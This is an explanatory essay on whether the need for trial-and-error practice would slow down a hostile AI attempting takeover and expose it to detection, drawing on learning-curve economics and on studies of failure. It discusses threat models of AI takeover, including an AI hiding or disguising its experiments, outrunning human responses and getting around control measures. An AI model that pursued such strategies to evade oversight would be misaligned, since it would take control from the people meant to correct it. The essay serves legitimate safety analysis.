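# Learning by Doing as a Time Cost and Detection Risk for an AI Acquiring Practical Knowledge

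## The argument that learning by doing would slow and expose a hostile AI

Learning by doing means improving at an activity by doing it and observing the results, rather than by studying beforehand. Economists used the idea to explain why goods get cheaper to make as factories make more of them. In AI safety, it supports an argument about AI takeover, in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. According to this argument, a hostile AI could not win on its first attempt. It would have to practise, which would take time and produce failures, and people who saw the failures could step in before the AI was ready.

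One clear version of the argument is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine that can do nearly any intellectual work people do) will kill everyone. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs a decisive new technology, gets people who don't know what they are making to build the first stage of it, and then kills everyone at once. He calls this a lower bound on what a powerful enough mind could do, so he expects a real one to find something better. His sketch includes no failed prototypes or bad batches.

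About a week later, Nikita Sokolsky (2022) objected in *Contra EY* that this smoothness was an unstated assumption. Human inventors need a lot of trial and error, but Yudkowsky's scenario included none for the AI. Sokolsky imagines an AI running on computers that cannot move, which would depend on people to carry out its experiments until it had built its own machines. He expects this dependence to last at least thirty years, based on how long aircraft, submarines and other inventions took to mature. He thinks a public failure during those years would turn people against every machine capable of running the AI, and that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would foresee this.

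Sokolsky accepts that the danger is real but disputes how quickly it would arrive. In his forecast the AI still destroys humanity, but only after spending decades gaining control of supply chains with human permission. Yudkowsky warns that people get only one try at making a dangerous AI safe, because a failure kills them. Sokolsky in effect applies the same reasoning to the AI, which also gets only one try if its first visible failure makes people shut it down.

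### Practical knowledge, and two ways of lacking it

When someone learns to bake bread from a good recipe, each loaf is a trial, meaning one attempt in the physical or social world whose result teaches the learner something. The first loaf comes out dense, and the third burns at the back, where the oven runs hot. By the tenth, the baker has practical knowledge, meaning she knows how to make the recipe work under real conditions, in that kitchen and with that flour. She can add some of this to the recipe card, such as when to turn the tin, but she may not be able to write down how dough feels when it has been kneaded enough. That feel is tacit knowledge, the part of practical knowledge that people use but have not put into words, or cannot.

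Some of the knowledge an AI lacks is known to people but unwritten, and some is not yet known to anyone. Writers on AI takeover often treat the two as one kind. A baker knows how dough should feel and could show an apprentice, for example, but no baker can say how the same dough will rise in an oven of a design that no one has ever lit.

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes learning what people already know from gaining new knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor write that much of what organisations know is tacit, so AI products have to learn through use in each sector, and for complex tasks perhaps in each organisation. Gaining new knowledge will probably require experiments on people or institutions, from drug tests to economic policy, and they expect the social costs of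 experimenting to limit the pace.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends the point about missing knowledge. He asks how good AI systems would be at programming if the internet had never existed, and suggests that they have roughly that little to learn from for most other kinds of work. Their training text contains descriptions of the work and advice about it, but no record of the steps. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Some data, such as how customers respond to a product, do not exist until somebody offers the product, so being able to learn very efficiently from data does not help before then. Reed admits that his claim about what AI companies lack is partly a guess. He is also arguing against the belief that automating AI research would soon produce superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly everything), which is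 not Sokolsky's target.

The difference matters because an AI could get the two kinds of knowledge in different ways, by paying or persuading people to share what they have never written down or to do the skilled work themselves. Timothy B. Lee's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from his newsletter Understanding AI, rests on the claim that knowledge matters at least as much as computing power in most important tasks. In his replies to readers, Lee adds that the useful information is scattered in small pieces across a firm or an industry, and that workers couldn't put some of it into words even if asked. He doubts that an AI could collect it much faster than a person could. He thinks that if a stranger kept asking a company's staff oddly specific questions, the company would realize something was wrong and tell them to stop answering.

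An AI cannot buy practical knowledge that nobody has yet. It must run a trial, get someone else to run it, or work out the answer from existing evidence. A large part of the dispute is over how often existing evidence would be enough.

### The five premises

Put together, the case for a slow and visible takeover attempt has five premises:

1. Takeover requires practical knowledge that the AI lacks.
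2. Only trials in the world can supply that knowledge.
3. The trials take a long time.
4. People notice the failures and recognise what caused them.
5. People act in time.

The conclusion that humanity would get a usable warning depends on all five premises. If the AI already knows enough, it has no reason to run trials, so there are no failures to see. If it can learn what it needs from simulations or old records, nobody will see it learning. If its trials take only a weekend, there is no window for intervention, meaning the time left to stop a threat after people have noticed and recognised it. If its failures look like ordinary accidents, they warn nobody. And even people who understand what they are seeing may argue about it until it is too late. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and the chances were independent, there would be only about a one-in-three chance that all five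 were true. Even without a warning, the AI's plan could still fail for other reasons.

The premises are not independent. One reader of *Contra EY* agreed that an AGI would need plenty of trial and error to develop a major new technology but doubted that it would be as slow as people are. He thought that having to work in secret could slow it down a lot, but he expected it to be much faster than human researchers if people cooperated. So if an AI hides its trials, premise 4 becomes weaker and premise 3 stronger. If it works openly on a project people have approved, premise 3 becomes weaker and premise 4 stronger, but only in the sense that people see every failure, and they take the failures for a normal part of research.

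Premises 2 and 3 are also matters of degree. Lee had argued that a million fast AIs could design a rocket sooner than a human team, but that somebody would still have to build and test it. A reader answered that a superintelligence could still run some tests, as long as they were few and quick enough for it to stay ahead of the people who might stop it. In that case, the warning could be useless even if premise 2 is true.

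Sokolsky comes closest to holding all five. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, by another critic on his side, defends the fourth against the suggestion that an AI could disguise its experiments as harmless ones. The critic argues that most of what the AI had to learn would be specific to nanomachines, so experiments on something else would not teach it. Both critics claim that the AI would be delayed, but neither claims that this removes the need to align AI with human wishes.

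Narayanan and Kapoor support the last two premises with a different argument. They expect any AI to have to prove itself in minor tasks before an organisation trusts it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or stole, they argue, its owners would shut it down and redesign it at once. This is persuasive about clumsy systems, but an AI that behaves well until it has power is a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that case as an engineering problem for developers to solve, in keeping with their view that catastrophe from misaligned AI is speculative. Lee's conclusion depends less on detection. He thinks knowledge in one field doesn't convert into knowledge in another, so the world will contain many AIs with different strengths and none able to take over.

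Yudkowsky mainly rejects premises 2 and 3. He expects minds much smarter than ours to learn from less evidence than we need, and sees no reason why events should unfold slowly enough for humans to react. He does accept something like premise 4. He says that developers training an AI for some enormous task would not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. He infers that an AI able to do such a task must be able to do it without practising it first.

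Thane Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* fairly states the view it attacks, that an AI would need to experiment for a long time and would give people "many opportunities to notice what it's doing and stop it". Ruthenis denies premise 2 because he thinks practice is useful only for what it reveals about how the world works, and that this can sometimes be learned in other ways. He also suspects that disagreement about the importance of practice is one of the main reasons people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ so much.

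### Whether existing knowledge already suffices

Everything else here depends on premise 1. The argument fails if people already know enough to cause a catastrophe and an AI can read what they know.

Sokolsky partly concedes the point. He considers an AI that wants humanity dead and doesn't care about its own survival, and he sorts its options into two groups. Some need new technology, and therefore decades of trial and error. The rest are things people could do today, such as tricking a nuclear power into launching its weapons. He says AI would at worst raise this existing risk somewhat, since the world has come close to nuclear war without any AI. One reader replied that he would be far more than somewhat worried if a country had firmly decided to do any of the things on Sokolsky's list, and that an AI might hide better than a country and would not consist of people who want to stay alive.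 The reply seems right. People already know how to carry out such plans, so lack of know-how does not explain why nobody has, and an AI's lack of practice offers no protection against them.

The question is harder for new technology. The same reader imagined that an AGI appearing in 1760 with little knowledge of the world would need many experiments, and perhaps eighty years, to get established. An AGI today could take atoms and their laws as given, along with everything else people have recorded since. Ruthenis makes a similar point with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists already had the data it learned from, but people had not managed to extract the answer.

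Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, uses a thought experiment with the opposite moral in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). Luuk asks why Archimedes did not discover relativity. Archimedes was intelligent enough, but he lacked algebraic notation, calculus, a long record of planetary observations and the nineteenth-century measurements of light that prompted Einstein's theory. Luuk argues that a superintelligence would likewise start from what its contemporaries know. The two thought experiments are compatible, because in both, success depends on the distance between present knowledge and what the AI wants to build. Neither measures that distance for any actual technology, and the reader who proposed the 1760 case was himself unsure whether people already have most of the knowledge that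 nanotechnology requires.

In an appendix, Luuk answers the objection that existing knowledge is enough for an AI to cause a catastrophe. He writes K(t₀) for the relevant knowledge the AI can use when it starts running, and K* for the amount that would be enough. K(t₀) includes what the AI can read with its initial access, but not what it would have to get by experiment or by breaking into other systems.

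If K(t₀) ≥ K*, Luuk grants that discovery no longer holds the AI back. The obstacle is then control, which he defines as the set of actions the AI can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. An AI may know exactly how to operate a dangerous installation and still be unable to do so if two people must separately confirm the order. If K(t₀) < K*, whether because essential details are missing or tacit or because the published ones are unreliable, the AI has to run tests. In physical fields, Luuk expects important advances to take months to years however intelligent the AI is.

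Luuk advises restricting what AI systems can do and know instead of how intelligent they are, and the reply supports that advice in both cases. It gives less support to premise 1. If the AI already knows enough, any protection comes from locks and approvals, which need not produce a series of visible failures. Luuk also concedes that these safeguards cannot stop an AI that gets around them before anyone responds and acts as soon as it has control. He thinks this is typical of purely digital settings, such as financial transfers at machine speed. He leaves open which of the two cases applies to any particular plan.

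The knowledge an AI needs, K*, depends on the means it uses, so it varies from plan to plan. Luuk notes that pressing a single button takes very little knowledge, while running a system that needs hundreds of operations in exact order takes a lot. An AI would need to know how to operate a weapon people have already built, or how to make a new one.

Premise 1 looks strong if the AI's goal is to take over and outlast humanity, rather than only to kill people. Such an AI would need someone or something to keep its computers running. Sokolsky uses the old example of the pencil, which depends on loggers, miners, railways and power stations in several countries. The AI would have to replace all that labour with machines it controlled before it could do without people. Nobody has done this, so nobody has the practical knowledge it requires. A commenter whom Sokolsky quotes pointed out in 2022 that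 even highly automated factories make a fixed set of products, need physical changes to make anything else and rely on staff to bring in materials and finish the goods.

The argument looks weaker for an AI that takes control and keeps people working through pay, persuasion or threats. Luuk observes that leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state have done enormous harm with little understanding of economics or engineering, because they controlled the institutions and the personnel. An AI in that position would need to know whom to approach in a given ministry or company and what would get them to cooperate, rather than how to make a pencil. Lee's point about scattered, unwritten knowledge applies to that at least as much as to engineering.

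## How repeated trials improve performance

An AI that lacked practical knowledge would need trials to gain it. Nobody can count the trials needed for a technology that does not exist yet, but engineers and economists have spent ninety years measuring how factories improve with repetition. They summarise the results in learning curves, which relate accumulated experience to a measure of performance such as cost, time or failure rate.

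### From aircraft costs to a theory of growth

In the nineteenth century, psychologists were charting how people improve with practice. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, trace the use of such curves in manufacturing to Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. In 1936 Wright published an article on how the cost of an aeroplane fell as a plant built more of the same model. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* reports that Wright found declines in labour, materials and overheads, and that his estimates led engineers to adopt a "20 percent learning curve", in which the inputs for one plane fall by a fifth each time the number of planes built doubles.

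If c(y) is the cost of unit number y, the curve is

c(y) = c(1) · y^(−α)

where c(1) is the cost of the first unit and α (alpha) measures how fast cost falls. Doubling y multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), which engineers call the progress ratio. McNerney and colleagues give 0.8 as a typical value, which corresponds to an α of about 0.32. The 200th plane then costs 80% of what the 100th did.

If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost per plane by 20%, three doublings reduce it to 51% of its starting level (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Halving the cost therefore takes slightly more than three doublings, or about 8.6 times the cumulative output. A factory that has built 100 planes halves its cost per plane by about the 860th and halves it again by about the 7,400th. Most of the improvement comes early. The tenth plane costs 48% as much as the first, and the thousandth costs 11% as much.

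Wright's claim was about the average labour cost of all the planes built so far, according to *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a 1967 review. Later writers often plot the cost of each successive plane instead, but both costs soon fall at the same rate. If the average follows the formula with an α of 0.32, that rate is 20% for each doubling of the number built, and the latest plane costs about 68% of the average.

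The rate can differ from 20%. Benkard cites work by the economist Armen Alchian, who fitted curves to wartime data for 22 types of military aircraft and found that the rate varied by type. According to Jovanovic (1995), the gains from experience range from a few percentage points for some individual tasks to a tenfold improvement for group tasks such as assembling airframes.

Kenneth Arrow extended the idea from the factory to the whole economy in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He made technical progress depend on experience, which he measured by the total amount that firms had invested so far, whereas economists had mostly treated it as arriving from outside the economy at a steady rate, whatever people did. People run into problems when they make and use new machines, and solving those problems makes the next machines better. Knowledge is a by-product of activity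 in this theory, so people would stop learning if firms stopped investing. Critics of fast takeover scenarios apply similar reasoning to a hostile AI.

### Why trial and error gives this shape

Wright's formula describes what happened in factories but doesn't explain it. McNerney and colleagues propose an explanation in which improvement comes only from random trial and error. They treat a technology as a set of parts whose individual costs add up to the total cost. A part can be a machine component or a step in a process, such as moving a box across a room, which a factory might do first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt.

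The parts depend on one another. A heavier engine needs stronger mountings, for example. In the simplest version of the model, changing any part affects d parts, meaning the part itself and d − 1 others. Engineers record such dependencies in a grid called a design structure matrix, which shows for each part which others a change to it would disturb. A trial then has four steps:

1. Pick a part at random.
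2. Look up which parts depend on it.
3. Draw a new cost at random for every part in that group.
4. Keep the new versions if the group as a whole now costs less, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

Suppose first that there is only one part, that its cost starts at 1, and that each trial draws a new cost anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The factory always keeps the cheapest version it has found. After t trials, the average cost is

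c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

so nine trials bring it down to a tenth and 99 trials to a hundredth.

This happens because each success makes the next one harder. If the current cost is c, the chance that a random draw beats it is also c. When a draw does beat it, the new cost is on average c/2, so each success roughly halves the cost and doubles the expected wait for the next success. The share of trials that help falls from one in two at a cost of one half to one in a hundred at a cost of one hundredth. Steady proportional gains at ever longer intervals produce a power law, the mathematical name for a curve like Wright's.

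Nearly all of these trials fail. On average, only seven or eight of the first thousand trials on a single part improve on what the factory already has. The failures do little harm in the model, because the factory keeps its old version. A real project that worked this way would still leave behind hundreds of failed attempts for every handful of improvements.

Progress is slower when each change affects several parts at once. If it affects three (d = 3), a trial succeeds only if three new costs, drawn independently, add up to less than the old three. Once the old costs are low, all three new costs must be low too, and the chance of that falls with the cube of the total cost. Halving the total makes the next success eight times less likely, compared with two times when a change affects only one part.

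The other quantity in the model is γ (gamma), which measures how hard each part is to improve. The chance of drawing a cost below some low value c for a single part is proportional to c^γ. In the example above γ was 1. If γ is 2, good versions are rarer, and halving the cost of a part makes it four times less likely that a new draw will be better. McNerney and colleagues show that after many trials the cost follows a power law with

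α = 1/(γd)

With γ = 1, cutting the cost to a tenth takes about 10 times as many trials when d = 1 and 1,000 times as many when d = 3.

| Parts that each change affects (d), with γ = 1 | α | Progress ratio | Trials to halve the cost | Trials to cut the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 times as many | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 4 times as many | 100 times as many |
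| 3 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 8 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 16 times as many | 10,000 times as many |

With γd = 3, the model gives almost exactly the typical factory value of 0.8. This match gives some support to the model, though many combinations of γ and d would fit equally well.

The formula for α does not include the total number of parts, so having more parts does not change the long-run rate of improvement. It does prolong the slow start, because each trial changes only a few parts. A machine with thousands of parts can improve as steadily as a simple one if engineers can change each part without disturbing the others.

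This is easier in some fields than in others. In *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, Basnet and Magee (2016) try to explain why some technologies improve by 3% a year and others by 65%. In their model, which starts from how inventors combine existing ideas, interactions among components are one of two causes of the difference. They draw on the engineer Daniel Whitney, who argued that designers can split a computer chip into nearly independent modules because it handles information, but cannot do the same with machines that carry power. In those machines, connected elements have to match for power to pass efficiently, and one component often has to do several jobs to keep the machine a reasonable size. Side effects such as waste heat and corrosion create further interactions. If Whitney is right, the rapid progress of chips is a poor guide to how many trials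 an AI would need to develop new engines, reactors or factory machinery.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge the model's weaknesses. Its trials are random, and they say that an intelligent designer should do better, a reservation that clearly applies to a superintelligence. The pattern of dependencies stays fixed, although engineers often redesign a machine to remove some of them, and anyone who wanted to learn quickly would start with a design that had few. They propose testing the model by computing d from the design structure matrices of real technologies and checking whether those with higher values improved more slowly. But γ is hard to measure separately, and d depends on whether the engineer lists whole systems or individual screws.

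The model's t is a number of trials, but factory records usually give the number of units produced, so researchers use cumulative production as a stand-in. Some use investment, research spending or time instead. Production is an imperfect measure of trials because a plant may build a thousand identical units without trying anything new, or try a dozen methods before finishing one. The finding that halving a cost takes 8.6 times the output therefore does not mean it takes 8.6 times the experiments.

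### Parts that hold back the rest

In real machines, some parts are far more interconnected than others. A part can improve through a trial that starts with the part itself or with another part that affects it. Smaller groups of parts are easier to improve, so a part's long-run pace depends on the smallest group that includes it and that a single trial would change. The machine eventually improves at the pace of its slowest part, because as the other parts get cheaper, that part comes to account for nearly all of the remaining cost.

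McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulations for each of three designs with seven parts. In the first design, the four slowest parts were equally slow, each improving through groups of two. Total cost fell fairly smoothly because a lucky trial on any one of them made only a modest difference. In the second design, one part could improve only through groups of at least four, while the next slowest improved through groups of two. Total cost stayed flat for long periods, then dropped suddenly when a trial on the slowest part succeeded. Two runs of the same design could look quite different depending on when the lucky trials came.

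A single bottleneck can therefore determine how many trials the whole project needs. With γ = 1, cutting the cost tenfold takes about 100 times as many trials when the slowest part improves through groups of two, and 10,000 times as many when it improves through groups of four. Improving the other six parts hardly changes these numbers.

Bottlenecks would also make it hard for anyone, including the AI, to predict when a project would succeed. Rapid early progress might only mean that the easy parts had come first. An outside observer might underestimate how close the project was to success, since a year without visible progress could end with one successful trial.

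### How much of the curve is experience

A falling cost curve does not show that experience caused the fall. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that people have often read Wright's relationship as causal and based policy on it, for instance by supporting a young industry so that extra production will push it "down its learning curve". But lower costs could also raise output, because cheaper products sell better.

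Cost and output could also both be changing for unrelated reasons. Suppose that an industry's cumulative output grows by 20% a year, while its costs fall by 5.7% a year thanks to better materials from suppliers. Cumulative output then doubles every 3.8 years, and costs fall by 20% in the same time. Plotting cost against cumulative output would show a perfect learning curve with a progress ratio of 0.8, even though nobody in the industry had learned anything by producing. Doubling output faster would not make costs fall any sooner. This possibility remains open, since McNerney and colleagues list researchers who think that time, or the current rate of production, predicts costs better than cumulative output does.

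Jovanovic warns that much of what looks like learning by doing results from costly investments at the start of production, when a firm trains its workforce, assigns extra engineers and gets its new equipment running. The benefits continue for years, so the gradual improvement seems to come from experience. He still concludes that learning by doing matters a lot, given the number of examples and experiments.

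The most famous example of learning by doing is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo vessel that American shipyards built in very large numbers during the Second World War. Output per worker rose rapidly, and economists treated this as a classic case of learning because the yards kept repeating a design that hardly changed. Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, used contemporary records in the US National Archives to compile new data on the yards' physical capital and the quality of the ships. His estimates of the rate of learning fell when he accounted for capital. If a yard installs better cranes while its workers are building their first fifty ships, a simple plot of labour per ship makes the effect of the cranes look like the effect of experience. Thompson also found that, although the yards did learn to build ships faster, some of the productivity gain came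 from building lower-quality ships.

Researchers have since tried to separate the causes by looking at individual improvements. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs*, a study of solar power, proposes identifying the innovations that lowered costs and assigning each to research, learning by doing or economies of scale. This takes a lot of work, but unlike a cost curve, it can show which improvements needed production experience.

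The corrections weaken the idea that skill comes only from repetition, which helps the case for fast takeover in one respect. If a good part of the improvement came from equipment and engineering effort, an AI could get that part by spending money, without a long series of visible failures. It would still need time to order the equipment, install it and get it working.

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, used detailed records from a major carmaker's assembly plant, where hundreds of separate processes each had their own course of improvement. Workers were an important channel for learning, but most of the knowledge did not stay with them. Levitt and colleagues note that this fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Presumably a worker could report a recurring fault, and once somebody had changed the procedure or the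 tool, the next worker on that job would benefit without having learned anything.

Practical knowledge that a plant has built into its procedures and machines is easier to copy than knowledge that exists only as workers' skill. An AI with access to the plant's records might learn much of what the workers had discovered without repeating their trials. But it would be learning solutions to one plant's problems, and it would still have to find out how much of that knowledge applied to anything else.

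### Forgetting

Experience can also disappear, and the best-documented case is the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a large passenger jet. Benkard obtained Lockheed's labour figures for each of the 250 planes it built between 1970 and 1984. The figures cover the company's own fabrication, assembly and flight testing, but not subcontracted sections such as the complete wing.

Lockheed's first 112 planes followed the textbook learning curve. Labour per plane fell by about 30% with each doubling of output, and the 112th, built in the fifth year of production, took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. Hours per plane then began to rise, although Lockheed was building the same aircraft in the same plants and had more experience than ever.

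Benkard considered several explanations for the increase in labor hours per plane. A strike in late 1977 came at about the time the increase began, but the hours peaked again three years later, with plane number 181. If Lockheed had been keeping idle workers on the payroll, the hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked when output was high. Changes in the speed of the production line explained little.

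What fitted was a simple change to the meaning of experience. Wright's formula counts every plane equally, however long ago the factory built it. Benkard instead let the stock of experience shrink each month:

E(t) = δ · E(t − 1) + q(t − 1)

Here E(t) is the firm's experience in month t, q(t − 1) is the number of planes it finished the month before, and δ is the fraction of experience that survives from one month to the next. The best estimate of δ was about 0.96. At that rate, if Lockheed had built no more planes, it would have kept about 61% (0.96^12) of its experience after a year and lost almost two-fifths.

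The most likely reason is that Lockheed's experience was held by its workers, who kept changing jobs. Orders varied so much that output ranged from 4 to 42 planes a year, and the company laid people off and later had to train new ones. Under its union contract, senior workers could claim vacancies in higher grades, or displace junior colleagues during layoffs. One vacancy could cause as many as ten people to change positions, and several of them would have to learn a new job.

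Introducing a new version of the plane in 1978 worsened Lockheed's production performance. The new model had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo layout. Benkard estimates that only about 70% of its production tasks overlapped with those for the older models, even though the same plants built both. He takes this as an upper limit on how much experience would carry over to an entirely different aircraft.

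The TriStar is probably the clearest case of a learning curve that reflects experience. Lockheed made no major technical changes after production began, and Benkard's model assumes a plant of fixed size, so new equipment cannot explain much of the pattern, though it could in the shipyards. A model that includes forgetting and incomplete transfer of experience between versions of the plane fits the labour figures almost perfectly, including the turning points.

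The formula implies that slow practice can build up only so much experience. A firm that finishes one plane a month and keeps 96% of its experience each month will never have more than 25 planes' worth, because at that level it loses one plane's worth each month, as much as it gains. A hostile AI that depended on human workers and kept its project small to avoid attention could face the same limit, because the people it had trained would leave and it would have to train others.

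How far this generalises is uncertain. Other economists had reported even faster forgetting in the wartime shipyards than at Lockheed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, estimated it again from primary records, accounting for changes in the mix of ships, and found much less forgetting than they had, possibly none. At the car plant that Levitt and his colleagues studied, most of the knowledge would presumably have survived the workers' departure. An AI that kept complete records of its trials could avoid much of the loss that comes from staff turnover, at least for whatever its instruments could record.

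### What the curves leave out

All these curves start with a finished unit that works and leave out the years of design and testing before it. Benkard dates the completion of each TriStar by its first flight, so all 250 aeroplanes in his data flew. The first took six times as much labour as the 112th, but it was already an airliner. Wright's formula likewise starts from c(1), the cost of the first finished unit, and does not include attempts that produced nothing.

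The model of random trials has the same limit. Every design it generates works, and the worst outcome of a trial is a more expensive version, which the factory rejects. The mathematics also requires a measure of performance that adds up across the parts, as cost does. Whether a new machine works at all does not add up this way, since one faulty valve among 1,000 components can make a rocket explode on the launch pad.

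For this reason, nobody can use a progress ratio to estimate how many attempts will fail before a new technology first works. Learning curves do apply after that first success. To replace the human labour behind its computers, as Sokolsky's AI would eventually have to, an AI would need enormous numbers of cheap, reliable machines, and it would have to move down many learning curves at once. It could do so quickly by producing in large volumes, but large volumes are hard to hide. An AI that needed only one working copy of a new weapon could accept a very high cost for it and never go down a learning curve. It would be delayed instead by the number of attempts that failed before one worked.

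## Why first attempts fail, and what can be learned beforehand

First attempts at a new technology often fail, though perhaps less often than people expect. After SpaceX's first rocket, Falcon 1, crashed into the Pacific in 2006, The Space Review found that 25 families of rockets had succeeded on their first attempt to reach orbit, 21 had failed and two had partly succeeded. Falcon 1 failed twice more before succeeding on its fourth launch. By the third failure, according to WBHM's *Failure is an option. Here's why some new space ventures go sideways*, Elon Musk was warning that SpaceX would face bankruptcy if the next launch failed too.

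The count overstates how well first attempts went. It includes the rocket that launched Sputnik as a success, but that rocket had already flown as a missile earlier that year, and the first of those flights failed. Engineers also test engines on stands and scale models in wind tunnels before a launch, so the 25 successes came after many smaller trials. A hostile AI that could risk only one visible attempt would have to learn enough beforehand, either from small trials or without any.

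### What a new machine reveals in use

*The Problem-Solving Process* describes trial and error as a cycle of four steps. A developer thinks of a solution, builds a prototype of it and of the surroundings in which it will work, runs the prototype, and studies what went wrong. Either prototype can be physical or virtual. The surroundings are harder to copy because the developer can include only the features that seem to matter.

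*How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines what developers miss when they design machines. A large computer manufacturer had designed two machines for its own factories to help attach chips to circuit boards. One used a laser to inspect the tiny dots of solder paste on each board, and the other was a robot arm with a camera that placed the chips on the dots. Von Hippel and Tyre found 27 problems that users had encountered in the factories, that were serious enough to repair, and that engineers had since traced to a cause. Of these, 22 had surprised both the users and the developers.

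Some surprises came from conditions nobody had recorded. The robot's camera had to pick out metal patterns on the surface of each board. The developers tested it on the factory's sample boards, which happened to be green, and it later failed on light yellow ones. The factory's staff knew the colour varied but did not know the developers would be interested.

In another case, the developers' model of the factory was wrong. In the laboratory, they had used adhesive tape instead of solder paste because safety rules made the paste expensive to handle there. In the factory, the chips' legs landed on the sloping sides of the small mounds of paste, so the chips slid sideways when the arm pressed them down.

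Interactions between parts of the production line also caused problems. Some months after the inspection machine went into service, engineers working on a different problem made the boards' plastic coating slightly thinner. More laser light then passed through the coating and reflected off metal inside the board, which made the machine's measurements unreliable.

Von Hippel and Tyre checked whether the designers could have known about each of the 22 problems in time. In ten cases, the necessary information was already in the design laboratory, but nobody had seen why it mattered. In five more, people at the factory had the information and could easily have passed it on. The last seven arose from changes made after the machines were installed, usually because users had gained experience and wanted the machine to do something different.

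A designer with unlimited attention might therefore have prevented 15 of the 22, and a superintelligent AI would presumably come closer to that than people did. But nothing indicated beforehand which facts were important. Board colour mattered only because the engineers had chosen to use a camera, and yellow mattered only because of that particular camera and its lighting. If a machine has 1,000 properties and the factory has another 1,000, there are a million pairs that might conflict. Finding the pairs that do conflict takes little effort if you run the machine, because it stops working when it meets one. Von Hippel and Tyre report that most of the conflicts that already existed were found within a month of installation.

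Studying the original factory more closely would not have revealed the other seven problems. Von Hippel and Tyre compare the designers with the engineers who built the first supersonic aircraft. Those engineers did not know all the stresses the aircraft would meet, but they knew that those stresses would not change during the project. People in a factory do change the conditions, and so would people whom an AI was trying to overpower. The exact proportions mean little because they come from two machines at one company.

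Finding the cause of a failure can also require being where it happened. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that different settings hold different clues to what is wrong with a machine. The robot's developers discovered the problem with yellow boards only after they went to the factory. An AI would need cameras and other instruments in the right place, or someone there who noticed the colour and mentioned it.

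### Learning from repeated failure

A failed attempt is of little use unless somebody works out why it failed. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) asked whether organisations that launch rockets learn more from their failures or their successes. They examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, according to a summary of the study in strategy+business, *Making the Most of Failure*. Of these, 426 failed, or about 9%, compared with 44% of the first launches in The Space Review's count.

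Madsen and Desai found that organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. They also estimated how quickly organisations forgot what they had learned, as Benkard did for Lockheed's aeroplane production. After a year, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost insulating foam during launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. A few months later the same kind of foam loss led to the destruction of Columbia and the deaths of its seven crew. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned at least part of the lesson from Atlantis. The complacency that Madsen and Desai describe is a habit of human organisations, so an AI that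 examined every success as closely as a failure would need fewer failures to learn.

Some people fail again and again without getting any better. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*, traced repeated attempts in three fields:

| Field | Sample | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from the US National Institutes of Health, 1985–2015 | 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists | The application received funding |
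| Start-ups backed by venture capital, 1970–2016 | 58,111 companies involving 253,579 people | The company went public or sold for a high price |
| Terrorist attacks, 1970–2017 | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations | The attack killed at least one person |

In all three fields, the last failure before a success was better on average than the first failure, though the evidence for start-ups was weak. This suggests that people were learning, not just waiting to be lucky. Yet runs of failures lasted longer than luck alone would produce. Many people and groups never succeeded, though they failed about as many times as those who eventually did. Among those with many failures, the ones who never succeeded had made first attempts that were no worse. But those who eventually succeeded soon diverged, doing better on their second attempt than on their first and taking less and less time between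 attempts.

Yin and colleagues explain this with a model in which each attempt consists of many independent components, each with a score between 0 and 1. The components of a grant application include its budget and its preliminary data. When preparing the next attempt, the applicant finds the best version of each component among the last k attempts. If that version has a score of x*, the applicant replaces it with probability

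p = (1 − x*)^α

and otherwise uses it again. A replacement gets a random score. The exponent α (a different quantity from the α in Wright's formula) measures how willing the applicant is to leave a good component alone.

Suppose α is 0.6 and the best version of the budget scores 0.9. The applicant will still rewrite it about one time in four, and the new version will probably be worse. An applicant who looks back only one attempt (k = 1) typically loses the good version after about four attempts. One who looks back two attempts loses it only after rewriting it twice in a row, which takes about 20 attempts on average. For one who looks back three attempts, the average is about 80.

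The model has a threshold at k = 1/α. Nearly perfect versions turn up rarely but last longest, because the applicant seldom replaces them. Above the threshold, they last long enough to make up for their rarity, and the attempts keep improving. Below it, good versions appear but are then replaced, and quality soon levels off. With α at 0.6, the threshold is about 1.7 remembered attempts, so an applicant who remembers one attempt stagnates and an applicant who remembers two keeps improving. Remembering three produces the same long-run rate of improvement as remembering every attempt.

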